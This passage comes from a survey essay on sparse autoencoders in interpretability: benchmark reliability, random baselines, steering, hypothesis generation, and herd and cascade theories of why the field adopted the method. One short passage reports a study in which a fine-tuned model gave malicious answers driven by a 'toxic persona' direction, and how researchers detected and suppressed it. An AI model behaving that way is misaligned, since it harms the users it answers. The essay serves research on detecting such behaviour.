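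Korznikov and colleagues trained each baseline and an ordinary SAE with the same data and settings, on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. They then ran the usual tests. For interpretability, they scored each latent's automated label on how well it predicted which of 100 new passages activate the latent. For probing, they picked the single latent that best separated two kinds of text and trained a classifier on it. For causal editing, they copied latent values from "Tokyo" to try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken in Paris.

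The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 for interpretability, 0.72 for probing and 0.72 for editing. The baselines reached 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73. Guessing would score 0.5 on the first two tests.

These pairs make the baselines look slightly better than they are, because the baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The probing score is from the frozen decoder and the editing score is from the soft-frozen decoder. The table gives averages over three training runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

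| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. Across all layers, models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three runs each, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences. Interpretability also depends on which part is random, and with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Training therefore improves an SAE by these measures, but by much less than one would expect if these measures tracked the discovery of real features.

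Training can also change the soft-frozen decoder's random directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can consist of 0.8 times that starting point plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction. It can therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the permitted angle of a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that these SAEs must do well by combining nearly fixed random directions. But their calculation only rules out a latent that points straight along the feature, and a latent with a similarity of about 0.6 may be good enough for the tests.

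Tightening the limit to 0.95 partly addressed this by shrinking the learned part to about 0.31. The probing score was then 0.64 and the editing score 0.68, so the scores fell slowly even as the SAE lost most of its freedom to learn directions.

#### Why the result counts against the measures

The tests make it easier for an SAE to score well. A probing test that can choose any one of 73,728 latents will find some that separate two kinds of text by luck. The editing test trains a mask to select which latents to copy, and this training can find a workable combination in many dictionaries. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version of the SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test barely distinguished them.

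A score that a partly random SAE can reach is poor evidence that a trained one has found the model's features. It is also poor evidence that the trained one has failed to find them, since a perfect dictionary might score about the same. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs and explicitly decline to give a verdict on the method. Their result greatly weakens the argument that high SAEBench scores show SAEs recover real features, but it doesn't affect the practical comparisons with probes and prompts.

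To test whether SAEs fail, researchers need data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and sparsity. When some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to real text, four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly every one, but BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

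This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, because the artificial features were independent of one another and more crowded, with 20 active in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions for the real SAEs. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions did about as well as the trained one.

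### Can the benchmarks rank SAEs?

Most papers on SAE design report that a new penalty or activation rule scores a little higher than the last one, a much smaller difference than the one between a trained and a half-random SAE. In May 2026, David Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench and discover absorption, checked whether the benchmark can detect differences this small (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin 2026).

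He first ran each measure five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random choices inside the test. The spread of the scores shows how far apart two results must be for the difference to be more than chance.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable gap between two single runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
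| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Removing a misleading cue, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The fifth measure automates the experiment with professors and nurses and calculates how much of the classifier's bias disappears. The sixth switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether classifiers for related classes still work. The smallest difference in score that the sixth measure can reliably detect is almost as large as its average score.

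Both measures also failed a more basic check. Chanin reasoned that a sensible measure should rise as an SAE trains, so he scored copies of four SAEs saved throughout training. Both scores fell during training when the tests switched off 500 latents. Cue removal fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents. On artificial data with known features, its scores at large settings tended to be higher when the SAE's true quality was lower. He recommends against using either measure to evaluate SAEs.

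His last test was closest to what designers do. He trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, three times each, and checked which of 34 measures could tell the versions apart. Only seven did so clearly, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs, so a researcher who trained each version once and published the best would often have been reporting a chance result.

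Much of the design work of 2024 and 2025 relied on comparisons like these, so some of its apparent progress may not be real, and some real improvements may have gone unnoticed. The most reliable measure of SAE quality that Chanin tested was the probing test with 113 datasets. SAEBench took this test from a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose results were unfavorable to SAEs.

### Latents that stay silent

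Templeton and colleagues mostly left it to later work to test whether a latent is reliably active when its concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for this that takes few resources. They collected 15 passages that activate a latent and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

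In earlier methods, a model wrote passages from the latent's label. If the passages failed to activate the latent, either the label or the latent could be at fault. Tian and colleagues skipped the label, so a failure points to the latent itself. To check that the generated passages were fair, they had people judge 62 that had failed to activate their latents. The judges, who did not know which kind of passage they were reading, rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate a latent.

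Most of the latents tested in a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents did well. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on automated labelling, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the similar passages, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It fell with size in all seven SAE designs compared, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was meant to solve the problems of large dictionaries.

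These figures probably cover the easier cases, because Tian and colleagues left out latents that were rarely active or needed more context than a short passage provides. This removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent dictionaries. The figures also do not show why a given latent fails to activate, though absorption is one likely cause.

The trend with dictionary size complicates Anthropic's original plan. Larger dictionaries are supposed to include rarer concepts, but on this evidence their latents are also less dependable.

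### Interpretable latents and steering

Researchers often choose a latent for steering because its label makes sense. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, published at ICLR 2026, Xu Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by interpretability on SAEBench and by steering on AxBench. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.3, so they ordered roughly 65% of pairs of SAEs the same way, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. When the researchers kept only the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions, steering improved considerably and the link with interpretability disappeared. This fits Arad and colleagues' explanation that SAEs did poorly on AxBench because recognising a concept and producing it are different abilities.

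The largest steering comparison after AxBench used a target that is easy to check, the language of the reply. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The task is to make a model answer a question in a different language from the one it was asked in. A program identifies the language of the reply, a language model rates its relevance, and the score is the harmonic mean of the two.

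For each language, the experimenters averaged the activations over 10 million tokens of text. They subtracted one language's average from another's to get a direction, which they added to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it generated text. They applied the same method to SAE latents, averaging the latent values for each language, moving the latents along the difference, and decoding the result. They also tried prompts, linear probe directions, and neurons that respond to particular languages.

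| Method | Average over 32 languages | Chinese | Russian | Vietnamese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 | 97.6 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| Language neurons | 80.1 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 83.5 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 48.6 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 56.1 | 35.5 |
| Difference between average SAE latents | 42.3 | 85.4 | 67.6 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

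The plain direction scored twice as high as the SAE version. It also beat prompting, which had won easily in AxBench. In this test, the model often kept replying in the language of the question when told to switch languages.

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading the 42-point gap as a measure of how bad the SAE's latents are. Ready-made SAEs for this model existed at only five layers, so the plain direction could be selected from more layers. The selected layers were 20 for the direction and 25 for the SAE. They also found no sign that the experimenters had tuned the settings on separate questions. *CLaS-Bench* is also inconsistent about the SAE's steering strength. Its analysis gives 15 as the best value, but the selected setting that the survey reports is 5. Lamsiyah and colleagues interpret the result as favouring one complete procedure over another, without showing which part of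 the SAE procedure failed.

The SAE's decoder is linear, so moving the latents by the difference between two languages' averages moves the activation by the difference between their average reconstructions. That equals the plain difference between their average activations, minus the difference between the SAE's average errors for the two languages. If the average errors were the same for both, the SAE's direction would be identical to the plain one, and only the layer and the strength could explain the gap between the two methods. The strengths are hard to compare because the experimenters rescaled the plain direction to length 1 in activation space and the SAE's direction to length 1 in latent space, so the same multiplier moves the activation by a different amount in each method.

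The scores for single languages suggest that the reconstruction errors matter too. The SAE did well on Chinese but almost completely failed on Vietnamese and Japanese, where the plain direction had no such trouble. The experimenters suggest gaps in the training data as one explanation, and an SAE trained on little Vietnamese would probably fail to reconstruct much of what marks a text as Vietnamese. A better-trained SAE might close much of the difference in scores, but by this arithmetic, better reconstruction would mainly bring its direction closer to the plain one, which needs no SAE.

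One of the experimenters, Cheng-Ting Chou, had earlier reported much better results. *CLaS-Bench* cites 2025 work by Chou and colleagues that switched a model's output language with up to 90% success by changing a single SAE latent in its middle and later layers. The two results are compatible because a well-chosen latent can beat an average over all latents, and 90% was the best case.

Gains from steering also depend on how well the model does beforehand. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment that strengthened SAE latents related to sentiment while Gemma 2 2B classified film reviews. The intervention raised the F1 score from 45.3 to 82.5 with the worst of four prompts, and from 86.4 to 89.4 with the best. Switching from the worst prompt to the best raised the score more than the SAE intervention did. A test with only the worst prompt could have shown a gain of 37 points. Sentiment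 is therefore one known target on which an SAE helped a little, even with the best prompt.

### Where SAEs did well

The strongest measured success is in forming hypotheses about collections of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, first posted in February 2025, Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues trained an SAE on embeddings of texts that each have an outcome, such as headlines and their click counts. Embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise each text's meaning. They then picked the latents that best predicted the outcome and had a language model describe each one, for example as headlines that mention surprise. Each description is a hypothesis that can be tested on new texts.

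On artificial datasets, where the properties that determined the outcome were known, the method recovered those properties better than the alternatives did. On real datasets, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as the competing methods, and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods that have a language model read the texts and propose hypotheses. The baselines were serious competitors, which a linear probe would not have been, because it can predict clicks without explaining them.

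In this procedure, a latent only has to pick out a group of texts that share something a person can name, and it doesn't have to be a variable that a language model computes with. A false lead does little harm because the researcher tests every hypothesis afterwards.

SAEs have also helped researchers debug a model. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a model that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code. The researchers looked for SAE latents that had become more active after the fine-tuning. Several seemed to represent characters with bad intentions. One, which they called a toxic persona, had the strongest control over the malicious behaviour, and its activity could predict whether a model would behave this way. Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely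 restored its normal behaviour.

The SAE gave the researchers the explanation that the model had taken on a character. They could not have collected labelled examples of this before they thought of it. However, they did not need an SAE to repair the model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Neel Nanda and colleagues also suppressed the behaviour without an SAE. They extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of one such model, and removed much of the bad behaviour from others by deleting that direction.

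### Does the division hold?

Peng, Movva and colleagues had already turned this pattern into a general recommendation in the title of their 2025 version, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a well-tuned probe to predict a known property and with plain activation directions to control one. They think an SAE makes more sense when a reusable set of latents helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions, or when it has a demonstrated advantage in precision or cost.

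The proposal fits most of the evidence and has a plausible mechanism. Detection needs a latent that is active nearly every time the concept appears. A latent that misses half the cases is still useful for discovery if a person can recognise what the cases it catches have in common. Low sensitivity and absorption should therefore harm monitoring much more than exploration. OpenAI's study shows this division within a single problem, where an SAE suggested what had gone wrong and a plain direction was enough to control it.

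However, the researchers who proposed this distinction also built the hypothesis method it favours, and several results do not fit it. Preventing a model from writing regular expressions was a known target, and an SAE did better than competing methods at it. The goal of the search system built by Formal and colleagues was fully specified too, and the latents worked because they were sparse enough to index documents. The experiment with professors and nurses also targeted a known concept, gender.

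That last case fits better with Samuel Marks's criterion, that SAEs should help when people cannot collect data that isolate the concept they care about, even if they can name it. Unknown concepts always meet this condition, since nobody can label examples of a concept they have not thought of. Some known concepts meet it too, and the regular-expression task came close because labelled examples were scarce. But scarce labels alone are not enough. Kantamneni and colleagues cut their probing data to a handful of examples, and SAE probes still brought no average gain.

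Several groups have compared SAEs with strong baselines on known targets, over many concepts and datasets, but most of the evidence for discovery, apart from the work on hypotheses, consists of cases in which researchers found something interesting with an SAE. Searching the training data was a good alternative to SAEs in Anthropic's auditing game, and Kantamneni and colleagues found the same errors in their datasets with ordinary classifiers as with SAEs. Discovery is harder to score because an experimenter has to hide something and count how often each method finds it. Some of the apparent advantage of SAEs in discovery may come from the shortage of such tests.

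The randomised baselines would be an obvious addition to tests of hypothesis generation. If SAEs with frozen parts suggested equally good hypotheses, the benefit would come from having many sparse, readable groupings of texts, and improving the dictionary's fidelity would do little for discovery. Korznikov and colleagues tested reconstruction, labels, probing and editing, but not hypothesis generation.

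Discovery is also limited because an SAE can only suggest concepts in its dictionary, which matters most for safety. In the artificial data with uneven frequencies, all four designs found mainly the most common features. Templeton and colleagues had seen the same tendency in Claude, where rarer concepts were less likely to have a latent. Headlines and customer reviews contain plenty of common patterns that nobody has noticed, but a model's rare dangerous behaviour is much harder to find. If an auditor searches for one with an SAE and finds nothing, the dictionary may simply have had no latent for it.

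## How can copying a leading laboratory be told apart from learning from evidence?

Researchers may converge on one method because each weighed the evidence and reached the same conclusion, because most followed a few people they respected, or because free tools made the method the easiest to start on. All three explanations predict a rise in the number of papers, so the rise alone does not show which is correct. They differ only in details such as who adopted the method when and what would have made them abandon it. Economists and sociologists have described these details in studies of other crowds, precisely enough to suggest what to look for.

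### Herds and cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) uses "herd behaviour" to mean doing what everyone else is doing even when one's own information points elsewhere. One of its examples is academics who choose a "hot" topic. To show how herding happens, Banerjee describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be better, by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable.

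Suppose that 99 tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% chance that A is better and chooses A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 people end up in restaurant A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

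In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an informational cascade. It begins when a person who has seen others' earlier choices does best to follow them, regardless of what he or she privately knows.

In both accounts, a cascade can form even when everyone in it reasons well and nobody copies out of vanity. Each act of copying leaves later people with less evidence, a harm Banerjee calls the herd externality. Sound updating, which means changing one's research bets in proportion to the evidence, can include treating other people's choices as evidence, but counting copied choices as independent would be a mistake.

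Responding soundly to evidence also means weighing how much a method would be worth if it worked. A method with a 20% chance of being worth ten times as much as a safe alternative is the better choice, even though it will probably fail. Someone who worked on SAEs while expecting them to disappoint was therefore not necessarily copying others.

### A cascade in numbers

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private evidence, perhaps from a quick experiment, that is right 70% of the time. Each sees what earlier researchers chose but not their evidence, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced overall follows their own evidence.

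The first researcher has only their own evidence to go on, so they follow it. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with the first researcher's choice, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second researcher follows their own. Both choices therefore reveal the evidence behind them. If both researchers adopt the method and the third researcher's evidence is against it, two pieces in favour and one against leave a 70% chance that the method is good, so the third researcher adopts it too, as does everyone afterwards.

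Copying therefore starts once one choice leads by two. The chance that both researchers in a pair have correct evidence is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both have misleading evidence is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases the pair splits, neither choice leads, and the next pair chooses under the same conditions. The chance that the field settles on the wrong choice is therefore 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. On average, the evidence of only three or four people decides the field's choice, and the chance that copying has not started after ten people have chosen is about 1.3%.

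| Who decides | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| One researcher alone | 30% |
| A field that copies once a choice leads by two, however many people follow | 15.5% |
| A majority vote of 5 independent researchers | 16.3% |
| A majority vote of 11 independent researchers | 7.8% |
| A majority vote of 101 independent researchers | Below 0.01% |

A field in a cascade is about as reliable as five independent people, even if it has thousands of members. The exact figure depends on what undecided people do. In the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues worked out, undecided people toss a coin, which raises the error to about 25% because a choice then reveals less about the evidence behind it.

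A leader who is better informed than everyone else can make the group less reliable. Suppose the first researcher is right 75% of the time and the others 70%. The second researcher then does best to copy the first, even when their own evidence disagrees, and so does everyone after. The whole field is therefore wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15.5% if the first researcher were no better than the others. Each follower still gains by copying, because they would be wrong 30% of the time if they relied on their own evidence alone. If Anthropic was a somewhat better judge of SAEs than most outsiders, those outsiders had good reason to defer to it, but their deference added almost nothing to what the field knew.

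Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices, a rule everyone might accept before knowing their place in the queue. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may help to keep groups separate at first and combine them later, so that newcomers can learn from several cascades instead of one.

### Research is not a queue

Scientists publish results as well as choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the evidence behind them. In the second case, everyone's evidence is shared, even that of people who copy, so enough contrary findings eventually change what people do.

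Even a few public findings can make a group more likely to settle on the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when private evidence is right 75% of the time and new evidence of the same quality occasionally becomes public. By the thousandth person, the chance that the group is in the correct cascade is 81% with no public findings, 86% with an average of one per thousand people, and 98% with ten. Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. If a field has copied two pioneers, one contrary public finding of the same quality is enough to make the next person's own evidence matter again.

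Publishing results protects a field from a cascade only if those results bear on the decision researchers are making. In early 2024, most published evidence was about whether SAE latents are readable, so anyone who cared about practical tasks had to rely largely on what other researchers were choosing to do.

Unpublished failures also weaken the protection. Suppose ten groups test a method and it helps only two of them. If both successes are published but only two of the eight failures are, readers see as many successes as failures.

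Researchers can also change their minds, whereas the people in the queue choose once. A wrong choice does less harm when it is easy to reverse, so trying a fashionable method is more reasonable than the calculation above implies. But someone who has spent a year learning to train SAEs loses some of the benefit of that work by switching to another method, and a student may have to finish a thesis first.

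### Copying to protect a reputation

People in a cascade copy others to choose the right method, but some people may copy to look competent. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own because they care about their standing in the job market. Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd" to avoid being evaluated from those who "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

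Suppose half of all managers are able and have information that is right 90% of the time, while the other half have information that is right only 50% of the time. Nobody, including the managers, knows which ones are able. Employers see each manager's choice and later see how the project turns out. A manager whose choice proves right has a 64% chance of being able, compared with 17% for one whose choice proves wrong, so every manager wants to make the choice that is more likely to prove right.

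Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success, and would earn 1 million if it succeeds and lose 2 million if it fails. The first manager has favourable information and invests. The second has unfavourable information, which cancels the first manager's and returns the chance of success to 60%. Investing would then lose 0.2 million on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2), so the company would want the second manager to decline. But the second manager invests, because investing will prove right 60% of the time and the manager's reputation depends on being right, not on the size of the loss.

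This example follows a correction to the original theory. Scharfstein and Stein held that managers copy in this way only if able managers tend to make the same mistakes, so that disagreement makes both managers look less able. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that shared mistakes are necessary only in a special case, which in a symmetrical example like this one is a project with exactly even odds. In other cases, managers can herd even if their information is independent, and shared mistakes strengthen the tendency.

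The parallel with research is loose, since nobody pays interpretability researchers for choosing successful methods in quite this way. Still, a student applying for jobs at laboratories that work on SAEs may find it safer to fail at an SAE project than at an unfamiliar one, where employers cannot easily tell whether the problem was hard or the researcher was weak. This motive differs from a cascade because someone protecting a reputation may privately doubt the popular method and say nothing, whereas someone in a cascade believes it is probably the better one.

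### When a crowd is a mistake though everyone is right

A field can also be too concentrated when nobody copies and everybody judges the methods correctly. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this point in a 1990 article on the division of labour in science. Suppose ten researchers can each work on method A or method B. A has at most a 60% chance of success and B at most 30%, however many people work on them. The first person to work on a method adds half of its maximum chance, and each further person adds half of what remains. With all ten on A, the chance of success is about 60%. With six on A and four on B, the chance that at least one method succeeds is about 71%, if the two succeed or fail independently. So four of the ten should work on B, even if all of them correctly think that A is the better method.

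Kitcher also noted that ambition can help spread researchers across methods. If everyone who worked on a successful method shares the prize equally, each of ten people on A can expect 6% of it, while one person alone on B can expect 15%. People gain by moving to B until seven are on A and three on B, where the chance of success is about 70%. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science's habit of giving nearly all the credit to the first discoverer also helps distribute researchers sensibly. But if researchers get jobs and publications for working on the popular method whether or not it succeeds, ambition leads them to crowd onto it.

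Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, asked how widely researchers should share their early results. Suppose a new method works in 55% of experiments and an old one in 50%, but nobody knows the figure for the new one. One group tries the new method ten times. The chance that it works four times or fewer, and so looks worse than the old one, is about 26%. If the other groups read that result before starting their own experiments, everyone may go back to the old method, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If three groups each run ten experiments before they hear from one another, the chance that all three get four successes or fewer is under 2%.

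In Zollman's computer simulations, communities that shared results less widely took longer to agree but were more often right, because some researchers kept testing each method for longer. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that this result holds mainly where learning is especially hard, for instance because the methods are almost equally good or the experiments are small. In easier cases, communities that share everything are right at least as often and agree sooner.

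Interpretability in 2023 may have been a hard case, since researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a method worked. Zollman's point also applies to abandoning a method. Negative results that everyone reads at once can end work on one that deserved more trials, so a few people who keep testing it can be valuable even if they are probably wrong.

### Bandwagons and standard tools

Many people can also make the same choice without copying or persuading one another, because the same suppliers have made it easy. The sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) studied such a case in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, using interviews, laboratory visits and documents. She defines a scientific bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. Her example is the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer-causing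 genes, called oncogenes.

The US National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987. The agency only introduced the category in 1983, so part of the early growth may have come from relabelling existing projects, but the shift was plainly large.

Fujimura attributes it to a package that combined the theory with techniques for cutting, copying and reading DNA. These techniques had once required rare skill, but by the early 1980s researchers could order the materials by mail and follow published manuals. One laboratory got so many requests for its oncogene probes, pieces of DNA used to find a gene, that a technician worked full-time making and mailing them. The laboratory eventually handed its stocks to a non-profit distributor, which charged only for upkeep and shipping.

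The package let a newcomer set up what Fujimura calls a doable problem, one that a laboratory could finish with the skills, money and time it had. A member of one oncogene laboratory said the work followed obvious steps of identifying a protein, cloning its gene and then sequencing it. A student working on the immune system moved to oncogenes after his professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." A senior scientist said that new assistant professors need preliminary data quickly to win grants, so they add a small piece to a popular subject and avoid fundamental problems.

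In her account, researchers' motives changed over time. Early joiners had scientific reasons, including the chance to study human cancer directly and to leave lines of work that had stalled. By 1984, she argues, researchers joined "primarily because it was a bandwagon". She based that judgement on interviews and on what people said at the time, not on a count of how many joined for each reason.

Calling the theory a bandwagon does not imply that it was wrong. J. Michael Bishop, one of its main promoters, shared a Nobel Prize for work on oncogenes the year after her paper appeared. A theory's popularity among people with career reasons to adopt it is weak evidence for or against it.

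SAEs are a close parallel, since free dictionaries and software served the same purpose as the mail-order materials. Under this explanation, two students who had never heard of each other and admired no particular laboratory might still both choose SAEs because they had the same tools and the same mentor.

Shared tools can also make a method more useful, because groups that study the same dictionaries can more easily check and build on each other's results. Adopting the method is then sensible even if a rival would be slightly better with equal support. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish this kind of uniformity from a cascade by how it responds to shocks. When people gain from doing what others do, each new adopter makes the pattern harder to break, whereas a long cascade is as easy to break as a short one.

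### What to look for

Different explanations can be true of different people, or of the field at different times, so it makes sense to test early and late joiners separately. What people wrote when they joined is better evidence than their later recollections, because people tend not to like remembering that they followed a fashion. The table lists what each explanation predicts if it accounts for most of the movement.

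| What to check | Learning from evidence | Cascade | Protecting a reputation | Common tools and supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | People repeat key results, and failures put them off | Few people check | People check but keep doubts private | People check that the tools run |
| Entry | Follows informative results from any source | Follows the choices of a few respected people | Follows jobs and prestige | Follows new tools, grants and training places |
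| Criticism | Has an effect in proportion to its strength | Even a modest public result can turn the field | Has little effect until a prominent person agrees | Changes opinions more than projects |
| Other methods | Keep a share that reflects their promise | Lose nearly all newcomers | Look risky to newcomers | Survive where they are as easy to use |
| Exit | Happens in stages as results come in | Is sudden | Follows a prominent person's departure | Waits for tools or supervision to change |

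Not every researcher has to repeat an experiment before relying on it. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that even among physicists, few can examine the evidence for every major theory. The useful questions are how many independent checks were made, whether a failed check would have changed anyone's plans, and what each check tested. Nanda's early replication, for example, gave evidence that latents are readable but almost none that they are useful.

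An ideal test would compare how researchers responded to two similar results, one from a famous laboratory and one from an obscure group. The papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Anthropic, both from autumn 2023, are nearly such a pair. But they came so close together that a researcher who started in 2024 could have been responding to either, and Anthropic's was much more detailed. Fame also partly reflects past findings. A laboratory that has often been right deserves more attention than an unknown one, so even someone weighing the evidence well would give its results some preference.

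A pure cascade should be easy to break with good criticism, although people often take a field's indifference to such criticism as a sign of herding. If a strong public result against a method changes nothing, careers, shared tools or honest disagreement about the result are likelier explanations than a cascade. If an argument has no effect when a student posts it but a large effect when the head of a team repeats it, the difference reflects deference, unless the repeated version came with better data.

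Counting the surviving alternatives is not enough to tell copying from learning, because the best division of labour is seldom even. In the example with ten researchers, it was best for six to work on the better method, not all ten. Finding the best split for a real field requires estimating how promising each method is. It is more practical to check whether the alternatives kept enough people to develop them properly, and whether users of the popular method tried to outperform them. Linear probes, for instance, never disappeared from interpretability, but a method can survive as a tool while few people test the newer one against it.

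Abandoning a method is the hardest sign to interpret, because prominent researchers usually give reasons when they do it. Google DeepMind's announcement included both a new experiment and a recommendation, so either might have persuaded a reader who dropped SAEs the next week. Researchers who began to move away from SAEs before an announcement cannot have been responding to it, though they may have been responding to earlier hints from the same people.

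How researchers change their work may be more informative than when they change it. A result about one use of a method should mainly affect that use. Researchers who responded to the probing experiments, for example, would stop using SAEs to detect known concepts but might keep using them to explore data. Researchers who were following a leading laboratory would be more likely to drop the method entirely and move to whatever the laboratory studied next.

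## Who says the field followed prestige, and who disagrees?

Several people who watched or took part in the SAE boom have publicly explained it. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, blames admiration for Chris Olah of Anthropic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who works on interpretability, gives much of the credit to Neel Nanda and his many students. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind defends its reason for betting on SAEs but regrets how it tested them. Most of these people have a rival method, a reputation or years of work at stake, so it makes sense to judge their arguments as well as count how many hold each view.

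### Genius worship

Under DeepMind's December 2025 post on its pragmatic strategy, a commenter thanked Nanda for changing course openly, since most people do it quietly. The commenter also asked the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", mentioning Olah and calling him a close friend of the inner circle. The approach had dominated for years, and the commenter thought the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". The commenter seems to be Hendrycks, because they claimed to have left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper that Hendrycks wrote with three colleagues, and linked to an article that he co-wrote in 2025.

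Hendrycks's charge depends on two claims, that the method had poor prospects from the start and that admiration kept people working on it anyway. Hendrycks gives no evidence for the second in the comment. Someone who shared all of Hendrycks's doubts about interpretability could still explain its popularity by free tools, available jobs or honest optimism.

Many readers disagreed with the comment, which surprised Hendrycks. One commenter defended paying attention to exceptional people, saying that sociologists have rejected the theory that great individuals cause nearly all important changes, but that some people still have far more impact than others. If a few researchers produce most of the progress, the commenter argued, it makes sense to follow them closely. The same person conceded that the forum overvalues theory compared with simple baselines.

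This is a good reason to read Olah's papers first, but a weaker reason to work on his topic. Anthropic already had the largest known interpretability team, so an outsider who joined the same line of work may have added less than one who developed an alternative.

In another reply, the writer distinguished a person's effect on events from their fame, and guessed that fame without much effect is common when a discovery is about to happen anyway and people need someone to credit. SAEs partly fit this description. Cunningham and colleagues published readable latents before Anthropic did, so the basic result would have become known without Olah's team. But only a company with a large commercial model could have shown that the method works on such a model.

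Olah also gave his admirers reasons for doubt. His July 2024 note "The Next Five Hurdles", published in Anthropic's monthly updates, described problems that interpretability still faced. Anyone who followed him closely would have read about them, but readers can take a famous researcher's caveats seriously and still copy his choice of subject.

### The argument against the method itself

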